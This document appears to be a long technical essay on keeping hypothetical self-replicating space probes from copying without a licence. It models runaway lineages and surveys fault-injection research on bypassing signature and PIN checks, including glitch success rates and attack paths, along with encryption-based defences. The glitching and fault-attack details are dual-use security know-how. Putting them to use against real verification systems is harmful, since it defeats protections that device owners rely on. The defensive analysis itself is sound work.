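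Scrubbing could have corrected Voyager 2's flipped bit, but not Voyager 1's dead chip. Engineers took five months to repair Voyager 1, waiting about two days for the reply to each command. For a probe ten light years away, that wait would be twenty years. The makers would also need a way to change the verifier's memory by radio. A command that can do this could switch off the licence check, so it would need at least as much protection as a licence.

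Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, notes that there are almost no data on how machines age beyond about 50 years. Over longer periods he expects solder joints and thin films to change slowly as atoms move through them, and tin and zinc to grow fine metal whiskers, and he adds that repair systems age too. His essay gives an engineer's judgement rather than measurements, but the lack of data is real. A flight of 10,000 years would last about 200 times as long as the Voyagers have flown, and about 42,000 times as long as the 87 days of CALIPSO data.

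## One unlicensed copy or a lineage without a check

A false acceptance gives the makers at least one probe that they did not permit. How much harm follows depends on how long the fault lasts and on whether the new probe has it too. (To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each licence permits one copy.)

A transient fault, such as a brief pulse in the circuit that compares the two numbers, makes the parent's verifier accept one false licence. Afterwards that verifier works correctly again, and the copy's verifier works too.

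A persistent fault, such as a flipped bit in the stored program, can make the verifier keep accepting invalid licences, so that the same probe copies itself repeatedly. Its offspring still get working verifiers if the factory builds them from the blueprint, but they inherit the fault if the factory clones the parent's working memory.

A heritable fault changes the blueprint's description of the verifier. Even if the parent works perfectly and holds a valid licence, its offspring will have no working check. Their offspring will lack one too, because the factory copies the blueprint as well as following it. Von Neumann wanted his machines to be able to pass on such changes, whereas the makers of a licensed probe would want to prevent them. Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, quotes von Neumann's proposal that self-reproduction "includes the ability to undergo inheritable mutations",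 a condition meant to exclude growing crystals.

### The threshold for runaway copying

Suppose that a probe receives k false licences during its working life and that each gets through with chance e. On average, the probe then builds R = k × e unlicensed copies. A forger's broadcast reaches those copies too, so each of them also builds R copies on average. Mathematicians call this a branching process. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller on average than the one before, and the expected total, including the founder, is

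1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

If R is above 1, the expected number grows without limit, or at least until the probes run out of material. For k = 10,000, which is one false licence a day for 27 years, the results are:

| Chance e per false licence | R | Expected total from one founder |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 9 × 10^-5 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 9.9 × 10^-5 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 10^-3 | 10 | no limit; a billion in the ninth generation alone |

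At 10^-6, a billion licensed probes would still have about ten million unlicensed descendants in total, but that total would not keep growing. At 10^-3, a single founder is almost certain to start a lineage that keeps growing. Chance matters more near the threshold, and with R = 2 about one lineage in five dies out because of it.

Lowering k helps as much as lowering e. If a verifier checked one message a day for 10,000 years, it would check 3.65 million messages, and e would have to stay below 2.7 × 10^-7 to keep R below 1. Only messages that arrive while the factory has raw material count towards k, since a probe between stars has nothing to build with. If the verifier locked permanently after ten refusals, R would stay below 1 for any e below 1 in 11, or about 9%, but a forger could then disable nearly every probe with about ten messages.

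### Open verifiers and the cap on copies

Let d be the chance that a probe's verifier becomes permanently open, and let c be the most copies that one probe can build. Even if every offspring starts with a sound verifier, a fraction d of them will later fail open and build c copies each. This adds dc to R, so if dc is above 1, the number of copies can keep growing even without inherited damage.

In Ellery's scheme for filling the Galaxy, a first-generation probe builds up to 48 copies. With c = 48, the threshold for d is 1 in 48, or about 2%. The 31% chance of a false-accepting state estimated earlier for an unscrubbed flight would be far above that threshold, and even with a cap of four copies it gives R = 1.24. The two sources of unlicensed copies also add together, so if ke is 0.5 and dc is 0.6, each looks safe alone, but their sum is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1.

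Nobody knows what c would be. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, expects a copy to take a few years at most, while Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, assumes 500 years. A factory that worked for a thousand years would build about 330 copies at three years each, but only two at 500 years each. The makers would have to keep d below 0.3% in the first case and below 50% in the second. Marinko suspects that ageing materials and the difficulty of making every part from local resources limit such probes more than the laws of physics do, in which case c may be small.

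These copies arise unevenly, which the average does not show. Suppose c is 48 and d is 3%, so that R is 1.44. A founder's own verifier stays sound 97% of the time, and one founder has only about a 1.7% chance of starting an endless lineage. But among 100 founders, the chance that at least one does is about 81%. A small trial fleet could therefore look safe even though its design was above the threshold.

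### Faults in the blueprint

If a fault is heritable, every probe in the lineage has an open verifier, so R for that lineage is c. If c is 2 or more, the lineage grows however small e and d are. The makers therefore have to prevent every such fault in the population, which becomes harder as the population grows.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) estimates that exploring the Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one per star. In the ten-line check, about forty bits are dangerous, and most of them are in the stored answer, `ok`. Line 1 sets `ok` to zero, and the blueprint contains matching bits for that zero. If one of those bits flips in the blueprint, every descendant's verifier starts each check with the answer already set to "yes".

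Ellery and Eiben call an error rate of one wrong bit in 10^9 routine for space systems and one in 10^15 desirable. If an error in any one of forty bits could remove the licence check from a copy and its descendants, 100 billion copies would produce about 4,000 lineages without a check at the routine rate and an expected 0.004 at the desirable rate. Both figures are probably too low because they leave out errors in the description of the hardware, where one wrong connection could wire the factory's switch permanently to "on".

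### Why open failures come to dominate

Engineers can design a verifier so that most damage makes it fail closed. But the share of faults that fail open is a poor guide to what later generations will look like, because of the probes with damaged verifiers, only those that fail open leave descendants.

Suppose that 1,000 probes each inherit a different fault in the verifier, and that 999 of the faults make it refuse every licence. The remaining probe accepts everything and builds two copies, which do the same. After ten generations, its newest descendants number 1,024, more than all the probes that failed closed. Failing closed is still worthwhile because it makes such a lineage less likely to start, but the blocked probes do nothing to slow one that already exists.

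This selection requires inheritance, so it does not act on damage to one probe's verifier if the blueprint is intact. Among lineages that inherit an open check, selection would also favour any further change that raised c or shortened the time to build a copy.

Ellery and Eiben suggest that engineers might design replicators in which every mutation is harmful, so that no mutant could copy itself. They compare such a machine to a mule, which is normally sterile. Ellery also expects mutations to cause outright failure, because engineered systems are brittle. This seems reasonable for a motor or a furnace, since a factory with a broken furnace cannot build a copy. It is much less convincing for a verifier, which builds nothing. A probe that loses its verifier can copy itself as well as before, unless the designers make the factory depend on something only a valid licence supplies.

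Other probes are unlikely to remove a lineage that has lost its check. Some researchers have proposed that mutant probes might prey on the rest and hold their numbers down. Wiley replies that predators starting from one point could not catch probes already moving outwards at full speed in every direction. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, standard predator–prey equations predict that populations rise and fall in cycles rather than die out.

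### Telomeres and cancer

Ellery studied how cells limit their own copying before he designed his copy counter. A human cell loses 50 to 200 bases, the units of DNA, from its telomeres at each division and stops dividing after about 50 divisions. Egg and sperm lines need to continue indefinitely, so they use the enzyme telomerase to add the lost bases back. Most other cells carry the telomerase gene but keep it switched off.

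Telomerase is active in 85–90% of human tumours. The other 10–15% rebuild their telomeres by copying DNA from one telomere to another. Tumours that rely on telomerase can switch to this method when treatment blocks the enzyme. Cells that escape the limit telomeres place on division leave more descendants, so selection favours any available way around that limit.

A probe's counter could have a similar weakness. Ellery's machine physically removes a cell from its own tail, which is hard to undo by accident. But its factory also has to build a tail for each offspring, and if it built one too long by mistake, the offspring would be allowed extra copies. This is an inference from Ellery's description; he is concerned with the second counter, which limits the offspring per generation.

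Ellery proposes guarding against a failure of that counter with a computer virus stored in the blueprint's memory. If the machine begins a third offspring in one generation, the virus rewrites the settings of the machine's neural networks so that they cannot control anything. He considered setting every connection to zero, but worried that metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect the circuits. He prefers settings that make each network output only its own settings.

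The virus would add protection, but it has to work when needed. A fault that damaged the virus would leave copying intact, so this safeguard fails open, and selection would favour lineages that had lost it. Combining it with a licence and a physical counter would still help, provided that no single fault disabled all three. Similarly, cancer usually requires several mutations because cells have several independent checks.

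Sagan and Newman used the cancer comparison in 1983 to argue against building such probes at all. Wiley uses the same comparison to argue that the risk is small. A human body undergoes about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, roughly 100,000 times the number of probe copies needed to explore the Galaxy. If copying a probe were no riskier than dividing a cell, the risk for the whole Galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

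Ellery puts cancer at about 30% of deaths in developed countries. If we use this as a rough measure of the risk, Wiley's ratio gives a chance of about 3 in a million of a runaway lineage. However, this assumes that the makers' first design is as reliable as checks that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Wiley expects deliberate engineering to do better, but offers no measurement of a machine that copies itself. Ellery mentions a theory that cells divide unless something stops them, and says that this would not apply to a self-replicating machine. This difference favours probes, because a probe that needs a licence does not copy itself by default.

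### Copying errors that end a lineage

Errors could also stop a runaway lineage. Kowald argues that lineages of self-replicating probes would gradually deteriorate, and that this could explain why none has reached the solar system. He starts from ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. Ribosomes themselves contain proteins, so inaccurate ribosomes build even less accurate ones. Below a critical accuracy, each generation is worse than the last until the process collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above it, where living cells normally operate, the error rate stabilises.

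A probe's machine tools build the next probe's machine tools, so small errors in cutting and welding could accumulate in the same way. In Kowald's simple model, each generation is 95% as good as the one before, so generation n has quality S = 0.95^n. Building a copy takes 425/(S − 0.1) years. The build time is 500 years for the first generation and rises without limit as quality approaches 10%, after about 45 generations. If stars are 5 light years apart, the probes stop 225 light years from home. They need 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100.

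Kowald calls this a toy model and accepts that makers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid the problem, but he doubts they would want to. Greater accuracy needs more equipment and time, and the makers would not live to see results from distant stars.

Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can make copying as faithful as the makers like. This answers only part of the argument, because codes protect stored bits, whereas Kowald's probes decline "without a single bit being changed". Better measuring instruments, or reference parts that every generation compares itself with, would be a more direct answer. *Technosignatures* makes the simpler, general objection that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. It cites Ashworth (2022), *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, which re-examines the claim that such machines must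 fail after a certain number of generations.

Kowald's limit would be weak protection even if he is right. Ellery gives the local density of stars as about 0.004 per cubic light year, so a sphere with a radius of 225 light years contains roughly 190,000 stars. An unlicensed lineage could reach them all before it collapsed. Accumulating errors would also affect the verifiers that each generation builds. If a badly made verifier tends to fail open, and does so before the factory stops working, the lineage would lose its check before it stopped copying.

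Makers who want a long mission would have to solve Kowald's problem, and in doing so they would remove whatever protection it offered.

### Building each verifier from a signed master copy

The makers could sign the verifier's description before launch. Each parent would check this signature before building an offspring's verifier, and would pass on the description and signature unchanged. Every generation would then check its description against the version the makers approved, instead of relying on its parent's copy, so errors could not accumulate unnoticed.

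A damaged description would now get through only if the parent's verifier also failed. If one verifier in a thousand were open and the two faults were independent, the 4,000 open lineages in the earlier estimate would fall to about four. An open parent with an undamaged master copy would still build offspring with sound verifiers, so its damage would not be inherited.

The makers should sign the whole blueprint, not just the verifier's description, because the rest of the blueprint tells the factory to install and connect the verifier, and a fault could remove that step. One flipped bit anywhere in the blueprint would then block copying, so each probe would need spare copies of the blueprint to repair it from. Unlike encryption, signing leaves the blueprint readable, so copying wouldn't depend on a decryption key.

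A signature on the blueprint also cannot show that the factory followed it correctly. The machining errors Kowald describes could produce a faulty chip from a perfect blueprint.

### Testing the offspring before release

The parent could test each new verifier while the offspring's factory was still disconnected. A verifier that accepts everything would fail as soon as the parent sent it a false licence. A verifier with a damaged RSA key would pass that test, because it accepts only licences forged for that particular damage. But it would also reject a genuine signature, so the test should include one. The parent cannot sign anything itself, so the makers would have to supply the signature before launch, and a signed licence for zero copies would be enough.

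Rarer errors take more tests to rule out. If the parent tests a verifier with 30,000 false licences and it rejects them all, then e is below 10^-4, the threshold for k = 10,000, with about 95% confidence. At a hundredth of a second per check, this takes five minutes. But the result applies only to the verifier's condition at the time of the test, and radiation damage during the next flight could raise e.

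If the test misses an open verifier with probability m, a lineage with a heritable fault has R = c × m instead of R = c. With c = 48, the test must catch about 98% of open verifiers to keep R below 1. That rate should be easy to reach for a verifier that accepts everything, but only while each parent's tester works. The tester needs the same signed description as the verifier, because a lineage that lost both would have no limit on its replication.

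Wiley expects an advanced civilisation's probes to be intelligent enough to recognise severely abnormal offspring. But a probe without a licence check might not look abnormal, since it would fly, mine and build normally.

Selection can defeat a test, as it did in Charles Ofria's experiments with self-copying computer programs. Ofria tested mutants in a separate environment and tried to remove those that copied themselves faster. Some programs evolved to randomly skip the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and the survivors then copied faster in the main environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. He could measure and delete his programs because they shared one computer, but probes spread over many light years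 would have to carry records of their ancestors, and a fault could alter those records too.

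## Repeated checks, hardened comparisons and voting

How fast unlicensed copies multiply depends partly on how often a fault turns a verifier's "no" into a "yes". Engineers can make these false acceptances rarer while keeping a yes-or-no answer, either by hardening the program that produces the answer or by building several verifiers that vote on it.

### Rewriting a simple check

Stripped to its core, the ten-line licence check works like a password check:

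```
1  ok = 0
2  if v == h:
3      ok = 1
4  if ok != 0:
5      build_copies(1)
```

One fault at line 1, 2 or 4 can be enough to start the factory. *Software-Based Fault Injection Countermeasures (Part 2/3)* (Boone and Khan, 2021) gives rules for making such code harder to fault. The program should refuse by default, so that a skipped instruction leaves the factory off. The bit patterns for "yes" and "no" should mix 0s and 1s, and every other value should count as "no". In one of the paper's examples, "yes" is 1100101011111110 and "no" is 0001000010101111. To turn this "no" into a "yes", a fault would have to change six 0s to 1s and two 1s to 0s, and glitches seldom make both kinds of change at once.

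Boone and Khan also repeat each important test three times, so that an attacker has to fault at least three instructions. All three tests must pass before the program does anything dangerous. If passing any one test were enough, a fault would have three chances to cause a false acceptance instead of one.

The check could then look like this:

```
 1  answer = NO
 2  steps = 0
 3  if v == h:
 4      steps = steps + 5
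 5      if invert(v) == invert(h):
 6          steps = steps + 11
 7          answer = YES
 8  if answer == YES and answer == YES and answer == YES:
 9      if steps == 16:
10          build_copies(1)
11  refuse()
```

Line 5 repeats the comparison with every bit inverted, so a fault that forces bits to 0 is less likely to cause the same error in both comparisons. The step counter, `steps`, reaches 16 only if the program has passed through both line 4 and line 6. The command `refuse()` switches the factory off, so running it after a licensed copy does no harm.

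If the licence is invalid, a single fault has these effects:

| Fault | Simple check | Rewritten check |
|---|---|---|
| One bit of the stored answer flips | accepts | refuses |
| The processor skips one comparison | accepts | refuses |
| The processor skips line 1, and the last licence's "yes" is still in memory | accepts | refuses, because the step count is wrong |
| The processor jumps straight to `build_copies` | accepts | accepts |
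| The program reads `h` in place of `v` and compares it with itself | accepts | accepts |
| The comparison circuit is stuck at "equal" | accepts | accepts |

A jump to line 10 skips every test, much as the attack on the ESP32 V3 skipped the signature check. If the program compares `h` with itself, both comparisons correctly return equal. In hardware tests by Spensky and colleagues, two glitches apparently had a similar effect: they loaded the expected 32-bit number into the register that should have held the stored value, so the comparison succeeded. A stuck comparison circuit defeats every repetition because all the tests use it. Error-correcting memory does not help with any of these three faults, since the stored data can be intact.

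The step counter has limits too. In *Combining Static Analysis and Dynamic Symbolic Execution in a Toolchain*, Lacombe, Feliot and colleagues (2023) simulated single faults in VerifyPIN, a small PIN-checking program that researchers use for such experiments. They found five ways to get in with a wrong PIN in the basic version and six in a version with a step counter. The counter is meant to catch skipped instructions, but the simulated faults altered values and the results of the program's tests. The experiment therefore shows only that the counter did not help against those faults, since it did not examine skipped instructions.

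Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, can also undo these defences. A compiler may delete a repeated test because it looks redundant, so the programmer has to mark the variables involved and inspect the compiled code. Boone and Khan found no reliable way in C to make a program load a constant more than once. In the machine code for one of their examples, the second test compares a new reading with the first reading instead of with the constant, so a wrong value that got past the first test could also pass the second. They also warn that some ARM chips fetch two short instructions at a time, so one glitch can skip both a test and its duplicate.

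### Encoded comparisons

A processor normally reduces a comparison to one bit, and the branch depends on that bit. In *Securing Conditional Branches in the Presence of Fault Attacks*, Schilling and colleagues (2018) replace that single bit with a result in which many bits must have the right values. They first multiply every number by A = 63,877. Any two multiples in the permitted range differ in at least six bits, so the program can detect up to five flipped bits in one number.

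To test whether two encoded numbers are equal, the program subtracts each from the other. It adds 14,991 to both differences, divides each result by A and adds the two remainders. If the numbers are equal, both differences are 0, so each remainder is 14,991 and the sum is 29,982.

If the numbers are different, one of the differences is negative. A 32-bit processor represents a negative number by adding 2^32, which leaves remainder 5,570 on division by A. The sum is therefore 5,570 higher, at 35,552. In binary, the two results are:

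```
equal      0111010100011110
different  1000101011100000
```

They differ in 15 of their 16 bits.

The processor still has to branch, and a fault could send it down the wrong path even if the comparison was right. Schilling and colleagues therefore use a running check value that changes with every instruction, a more thorough version of the step counter. After the branch, the program mixes the comparison's result into this value. If the program takes the "equal" path with the result 35,552, the check value will be wrong and a later test can detect it. On a probe, that test would have to come before the factory starts.

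In simulations with the faults spread over the whole comparison, the method detected any three flipped bits, while four reversed the result in 0.0002% of cases. Protecting a secure bootloader this way made its code 2.4% larger and hardly affected its speed, because signature arithmetic accounts for most of its code and running time. These figures exclude the overhead of the running check value, and they come from a simulated processor, not from tests that induced faults in a physical one.

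### Hardware tests of GlitchResistor

Spensky and colleagues tested their defences on a real chip. Their tool, GlitchResistor, adds the defences automatically during compilation. It repeats branches with inverted values, chooses codes that differ in at least eight bits, keeps an inverted copy of each sensitive variable and inserts short random delays.

They glitched the clock of an ARM chip and gave the attacker a signal that marked exactly when to strike. One target was the loop from their earlier experiments that waited for a variable to hold anything but zero. The other was a single test for a hardened "success" code. With all defences on, these glitches succeeded:

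| Length of glitch | Loop | Single test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 clock cycle | 10 of 107,811 (0.009%) | 0 of 107,811 |
| 10 cycles | 227 of 107,811 (0.211%) | 10 of 107,811 (0.009%) |
| 10 to 100 cycles | 258 of 98,010 (0.263%) | 3 of 98,010 (0.003%) |

Spensky and colleagues write that GlitchResistor stopped every single glitch they tried, but by their own count ten got through in the loop. They attribute such successes to the fact that the program could read the loop's variable only once, so a wrong reading could satisfy both the test and its repetition. Their abstract also gives the lowest success rate for the longer glitches as 0.000306%, which is ten times too low, since 3 in 98,010 is 0.00306%. (They print 0.00557% for the 10 successes in 107,811, which would be right for six.)

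Even with these corrections, the defences work well against single glitches, which had ended the unprotected loop about 0.7% of the time. Their benefit against long glitches is less clear. In an earlier experiment, glitches of 10 to 20 cycles got past two unprotected loops in a row only 0.1% of the time. The glitch lengths differ, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.263% measured with the defences, but the defences are not obviously better than writing the loop twice.

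Another of their experiments measured how well a repeated test protects against a repeated fault. They aimed two identical glitches at two identical loops. Fewer than 2% of the first glitches worked, but when one did, the second also worked 14–38% of the time, depending on the value that the loop tested. If the outcomes had been independent, the second glitch would have succeeded no more often than the first, but a glitch setting that works once tends to work again.

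The random delays helped considerably against an attacker. Without them, 10-cycle glitches ended the loop 1,281 times instead of 227. The delays would not help against radiation, which strikes at random anyway.

### Faults that protection adds

Physical tests can try only a sample of possible faults. *ARMORY* (Hoffmann, Schellenberg and Paar, 2021) simulated 24 kinds of fault at every point where each could occur in a small secure bootloader, which hashes a piece of software and compares the result with the expected hash.

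Hoffmann and colleagues found 21 single faults that let unauthorised software run in one version of a program, and 8 in another version that the compiler had optimised differently. To protect against instruction skips, they then duplicated every instruction or replaced it with an equivalent sequence. Skips no longer let unauthorised software run, but the total number of faults that did rose to 111 in the first version (up 428%) and 233 in the second (up 2,812%).

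Nearly all the new faults were single flipped bits in an instruction. The protected program executed about three times as many instructions, so there were more places for a bit flip to occur. In one version, many flips made a jump land past the hash comparison. A probe's defence against glitching could therefore make random radiation more dangerous.

Adding a control-flow check, in which each block of code confirms which block ran before it, removed almost all of these faults. About two remained in each version, all permanent faults in the processor's registers. Such faults are a small part of the simulation, but radiation or ageing can realistically cause them.

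Some faults depend on details that a programmer doesn't normally control. Moving the hash routine to a different part of memory added ten exploitable faults in one version, although the source code was the same. Combinations of faults can be even harder to foresee. In one pair, the first fault skipped the hash calculation and left zeros in place of the result. The second made the program read the expected hash from an area of memory that also contained zeros. The comparison worked correctly, found that the two values matched, and accepted the software. A probe's program could avoid this failure by initially filling the space for the calculated hash with a value that is unlikely to appear elsewhere.

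### Doubled tests in WooKey

Lacombe and colleagues also examined WooKey, an encrypted USB storage device from France's national cybersecurity agency. Its bootloader can hold two versions of the device's software, called "flip" and "flop", and should start the newer one. After evaluators found an attack that started an outdated version, the developers doubled the tests in critical functions. Lacombe and colleagues still found 12 single-fault attack paths in simulation, and judged six feasible in practice.

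These six come from two weaknesses. In one function, the program tests whether both versions are ready to start. If a fault turns this "yes" into a "no", the program goes on to check only flop, and starts flop even if it is the older version. Doubling the first test did not help, because both halves had to pass, so a fault in either could produce the "no". The developers had guarded against a false "yes" without considering that a false "no" could also be dangerous. In a licence check, every "no" should lead only to refusal.

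The other weakness was a test that the developers had not doubled, in the function that looks up where the chosen software starts. Lacombe and colleagues proposed adding tests to both functions. These stopped all six single-fault attacks, but pairs of faults could still get past them.

### Three verifiers and a vote

A stuck comparison circuit or a jump to the final instruction can defeat any single verifier, however well hardened. Separate verifiers on separate chips offer some protection, because a fault in one leaves the others working.

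Suppose a probe has three verifiers whose errors are independent. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting an invalid licence and the same chance of refusing a valid one. If the factory needs approval from all three, a false acceptance requires all three to err, which has probability (10^-3)^3 = 10^-9. But a single wrongful refusal blocks a valid licence, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^3, or about 3 × 10^-3.

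If two approvals out of three are enough, a false acceptance or a wrongful refusal requires two verifiers to be wrong. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of each mistake is about 3 × (10^-3)^2 = 3 × 10^-6. Requiring all three approvals divides the chance of false acceptance by about 3,000 but multiplies the chance of refusing a valid licence by about 1,000.

The two rules also respond differently to permanent damage:

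- If one verifier refuses everything, unanimity blocks every later licence. The two-of-three rule still works, but both remaining verifiers now have to agree, so the chance of a wrongful refusal rises to about 2 × 10^-3.
- If one verifier accepts everything, unanimity still requires errors in both of the others, with probability 10^-6. Under the two-of-three rule, an error in either of them is enough, and the chance of a false acceptance rises to about 2 × 10^-3.

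Voting therefore works best when the probe can find and repair a damaged verifier before a second one fails. By the earlier estimate, a verifier has a 31% chance of ending up in a false-accepting state on a long flight without scrubbing. With three such verifiers, the chance of an open probe is about 23% under the two-of-three rule and 3% under unanimity. Even 3% is above the roughly 2% at which unlicensed copies can keep multiplying if each open probe builds 48 copies.

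### Faults that strike all three verifiers

These figures assume that the verifiers fail independently. Now suppose that 1% of the faults strike all three together and the other 99% are still independent. The 1% is an assumption for illustration, not a measured rate. The chance of a false acceptance under unanimity becomes

0.01 × 10^-3 + (0.99 × 10^-3)^3,

or about 10^-5. Almost all of this comes from the first term, the shared faults.

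| Approvals needed | False acceptance, independent | Wrongful refusal, independent | False acceptance, 1% shared | Wrongful refusal, 1% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one verifier | 10^-3 | 10^-3 | 10^-3 | 10^-3 |
| All three | 10^-9 | 3.0 × 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 3.0 × 10^-3 |
| Two of three | 3.0 × 10^-6 | 3.0 × 10^-6 | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 1.3 × 10^-5 |

Shared faults make false acceptance under unanimity 10,000 times as likely and remove nearly all of its advantage over the two-of-three rule. Unanimity still refuses valid licences about 230 times as often as the two-of-three rule does. Adding more verifiers would not help, because faults that strike all of them add 10^-5 to the probability of false acceptance whether there are three or thirty. To keep that contribution below 10^-9 with three verifiers, no more than one fault in a million could affect all three.

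A probe's three verifiers could share a power supply, a clock, a copy of the public key or a programming mistake. The same factory would also build all three from one blueprint. If they have the same design and the blueprint stores it only once, an error in that stored design will appear in every verifier of every descendant, and voting will not protect against it.

The makers could reduce these risks by giving each verifier its own power supply and copy of the key, and by placing the chips far apart. They could also use three different designs, each with its own description in the blueprint, and perhaps different signature schemes. This would make the blueprint only slightly longer, because a verifier is tiny compared with a factory.

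Separate copies of the key would be particularly useful with RSA. If radiation flipped different bits in two copies, a forger could make a licence that passed the check against either one, but the same licence would not normally pass both.

### The voter and the final switch

A circuit still has to combine the three answers and turn on the factory. A two-of-three voter needs only a few logic gates, but its output is again a single yes or no. If the voter has a 10^-6 chance of failing open, the chance of a false acceptance is at least that high, even if the verifiers' combined error rate is 10^-9.

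The same problem occurs inside a processor. Schilling and colleagues point out that a program can repeat a branch any number of times, but the same small circuit typically selects the address of the next instruction each time. A lasting fault in that circuit could affect every repetition.

In their repair scheme for satellites, Khojasteh Dana and colleagues assume that one radiation-hardened controller withstands both radiation and glitches. They accept that voting can cope with some permanent damage, but consider three copies of a processor too large, heavy and power-hungry for a satellite. Three small verifiers would be easier to fit. The makers could then put most of their effort into hardening the voter, which is simple enough to build from large, robust components.

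Designers could also do without an electronic voter. If each verifier controls one of three switches in series on the factory's power line, power can flow only when all three are closed. If one switch sticks closed, the other two can still stop the current. For a two-of-three rule, the line would divide into three parallel branches, each with two switches in series controlled by a different pair of verifiers. One switch stuck closed could not start the factory by itself, but it would let the other verifier in that pair start it alone.

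In both arrangements, a metal whisker or misplaced wire that bypassed all the switches would power the factory without any approval. So would a blueprint error that connected the factory to a different supply. Placing the switches far apart would make it harder for one short circuit to bypass them all, but would not prevent a wrong connection. To protect against that, the factory would have to need something besides power that only a valid licence could supply.

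## Withholding something the factory needs

Instructions can play that part. Suppose the makers encrypt the blueprint before launch, keep the key at home and send it only as part of a licence. Until a licence arrives, the factory may have power, raw material and a "yes" from every verifier on board, but it has nothing readable to follow. The argument for such a design runs:

1. The factory cannot build a copy without a certain secret.
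2. The probe does not hold that secret, or anything from which it could work the secret out.
3. Only a licence supplies it.
4. So no fault inside the probe can produce it, except by luck.

A probe has almost no chance of finding a 256-bit key by luck. If a billion probes each tried a million random keys a second for 10,000 years, the chance that any of them found its key would be about 3 in 10^51.

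In the ten-line check, one flipped bit in `ok` was enough to start the factory. The new program has no such bit:

```
1  licence = wait_for_message()
2  blueprint = decrypt(LOCKED_BLUEPRINT, licence.key)
3  build_copies(blueprint)
```

If a fault makes the processor jump to line 2 without a licence, the program decrypts with whatever bits are stored where the key should be, and the result is noise. The single faults that still defeated the hardened check, such as a stuck comparison circuit, do not supply the key either.

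The argument is only as good as its premises. Several published designs that resemble this one keep the secret on board.

### Blueprints that errors destroy

In February 1999, the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, co-sponsored a workshop in Monterey, California, on rules for machines that build products molecule by molecule. The June 2000 version of the resulting guidelines says that a replicator carrying a full description of itself should "encrypt it such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint". Freitas and Merkle, who helped to draft the guidelines, report that the physicist Freeman Dyson thought the most interesting idea in them was the use of encryption to protect against hijacking, and that he wondered whether cells had evolved a similar defence against viruses.

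The recommendation addresses mutation, not permission to copy, and doesn't specify who should hold the key. A replicator that carried its own key would comply but could copy itself at any time. The missing-secret argument also requires the makers to keep the key from the replicator.

Encryption can randomise only the errors that occur in the encrypted text. Von Neumann's scheme uses the instructions twice, first to build the offspring and then to give it a copy. A probe could therefore decrypt the blueprint to build the offspring's body but copy the encrypted version into its memory. An error in the decrypted version would then affect one body and would not pass to later generations through the blueprint.

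### What one flipped bit does in each cipher mode

Whether an error randomises the blueprint depends on how the makers apply the cipher. AES, the standard cipher, encrypts 128-bit blocks, so a longer text needs a mode of operation, a rule for using the cipher on many blocks. Mouha and Dworkin (2023), in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, written for the US standards institute NIST, say that many users expect a mode to behave like a cipher with one very large block. They mention many incorrect claims in online forums that damaged ciphertext (encrypted text) cannot be recovered.

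Encryption does not always randomise an error. In counter mode, a flipped bit in the ciphertext changes only the same bit of the decrypted text. The cipher encrypts a series of counter values to produce a stream of random-looking bits, and the program combines the stream with the text using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If the text is 1011 and the stream is 0110, the ciphertext is 1101, and XOR with the same stream turns it back into 1011. If a particle flips the last bit of the ciphertext, the result, 1100, decrypts to 1010, which differs from the original text only in the last bit.

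In cipher block chaining (CBC), the program decrypts each block and then combines it with the previous block of ciphertext. A flipped bit randomises its own block and flips one bit in the next. The table below compares the modes for a one-gigabyte blueprint (62.5 million blocks). Its first three rows agree with a comparison in NIST workshop slides (2023).

| Mode | Damage from one flipped bit |
|---|---|
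| Counter mode | 1 bit of 8 billion |
| Each block separately (ECB) | 1 block of 62.5 million |
| CBC | 1 block, plus 1 bit of the next |
| Wide-block cipher | the whole blueprint |

With CBC, more than 99.99999% of the blueprint survives. If the ruined block describes something the factory can do without, the offspring may work despite the changed bit in the next block. An attacker can do more than damage a block. NIST cites researchers who altered CBC-encrypted program files so that they decrypted to code of the attackers' choosing.

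Only a wide-block cipher does what the guidelines recommend. NIST calls its planned version an accordion, because it stretches to fit a text of any length. In 2025 NIST proposed developing three, all variants of a Google design called HCTR2, and NIST (2026) still describes them as a proposal. To decrypt, HCTR2 hashes all the ciphertext except one block, mixes the hash into that block, and deciphers it. The result starts the counter-mode stream that decrypts everything else. A flipped bit anywhere in the ciphertext changes that result, so the whole text comes out as noise.

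An all-or-nothing transform can achieve the same with an ordinary encryption mode. First, the program scrambles the text with a random key, then hides that key by combining it with hashes of all the scrambled blocks. If any block is wrong, the recovered key is wrong too, and none of the text unscrambles correctly.

If decryption produces only noise, a factory that followed it would not build a probe, but it might damage itself. To prevent this, the makers could begin the blueprint with 128 zeros and have the program stop if the zeros are missing after decryption. A fault could make the program skip this test, but the factory would still have only noise.

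### A test that comes back

The usual remedy for altered ciphertext is authenticated encryption, which adds a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that depends on a secret key. Mouha and Dworkin explain why an ordinary checksum is not enough. According to an older standard, the randomising effect of CBC could reveal errors, and version 1.5 of SSH relied on a simple checksum to detect them. Attackers bypassed it, and a patch meant to detect their attack introduced a flaw that could let them run their own code.

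However, a program has to compare the MAC with the expected value and branch on the result. NIST's two standard forms of authenticated encryption, CCM and GCM, both encrypt in counter mode, according to slides from the workshop FrisiaCrypt (2022). If a fault skips the comparison during a licensed run, a blueprint with one flipped bit goes to the factory.

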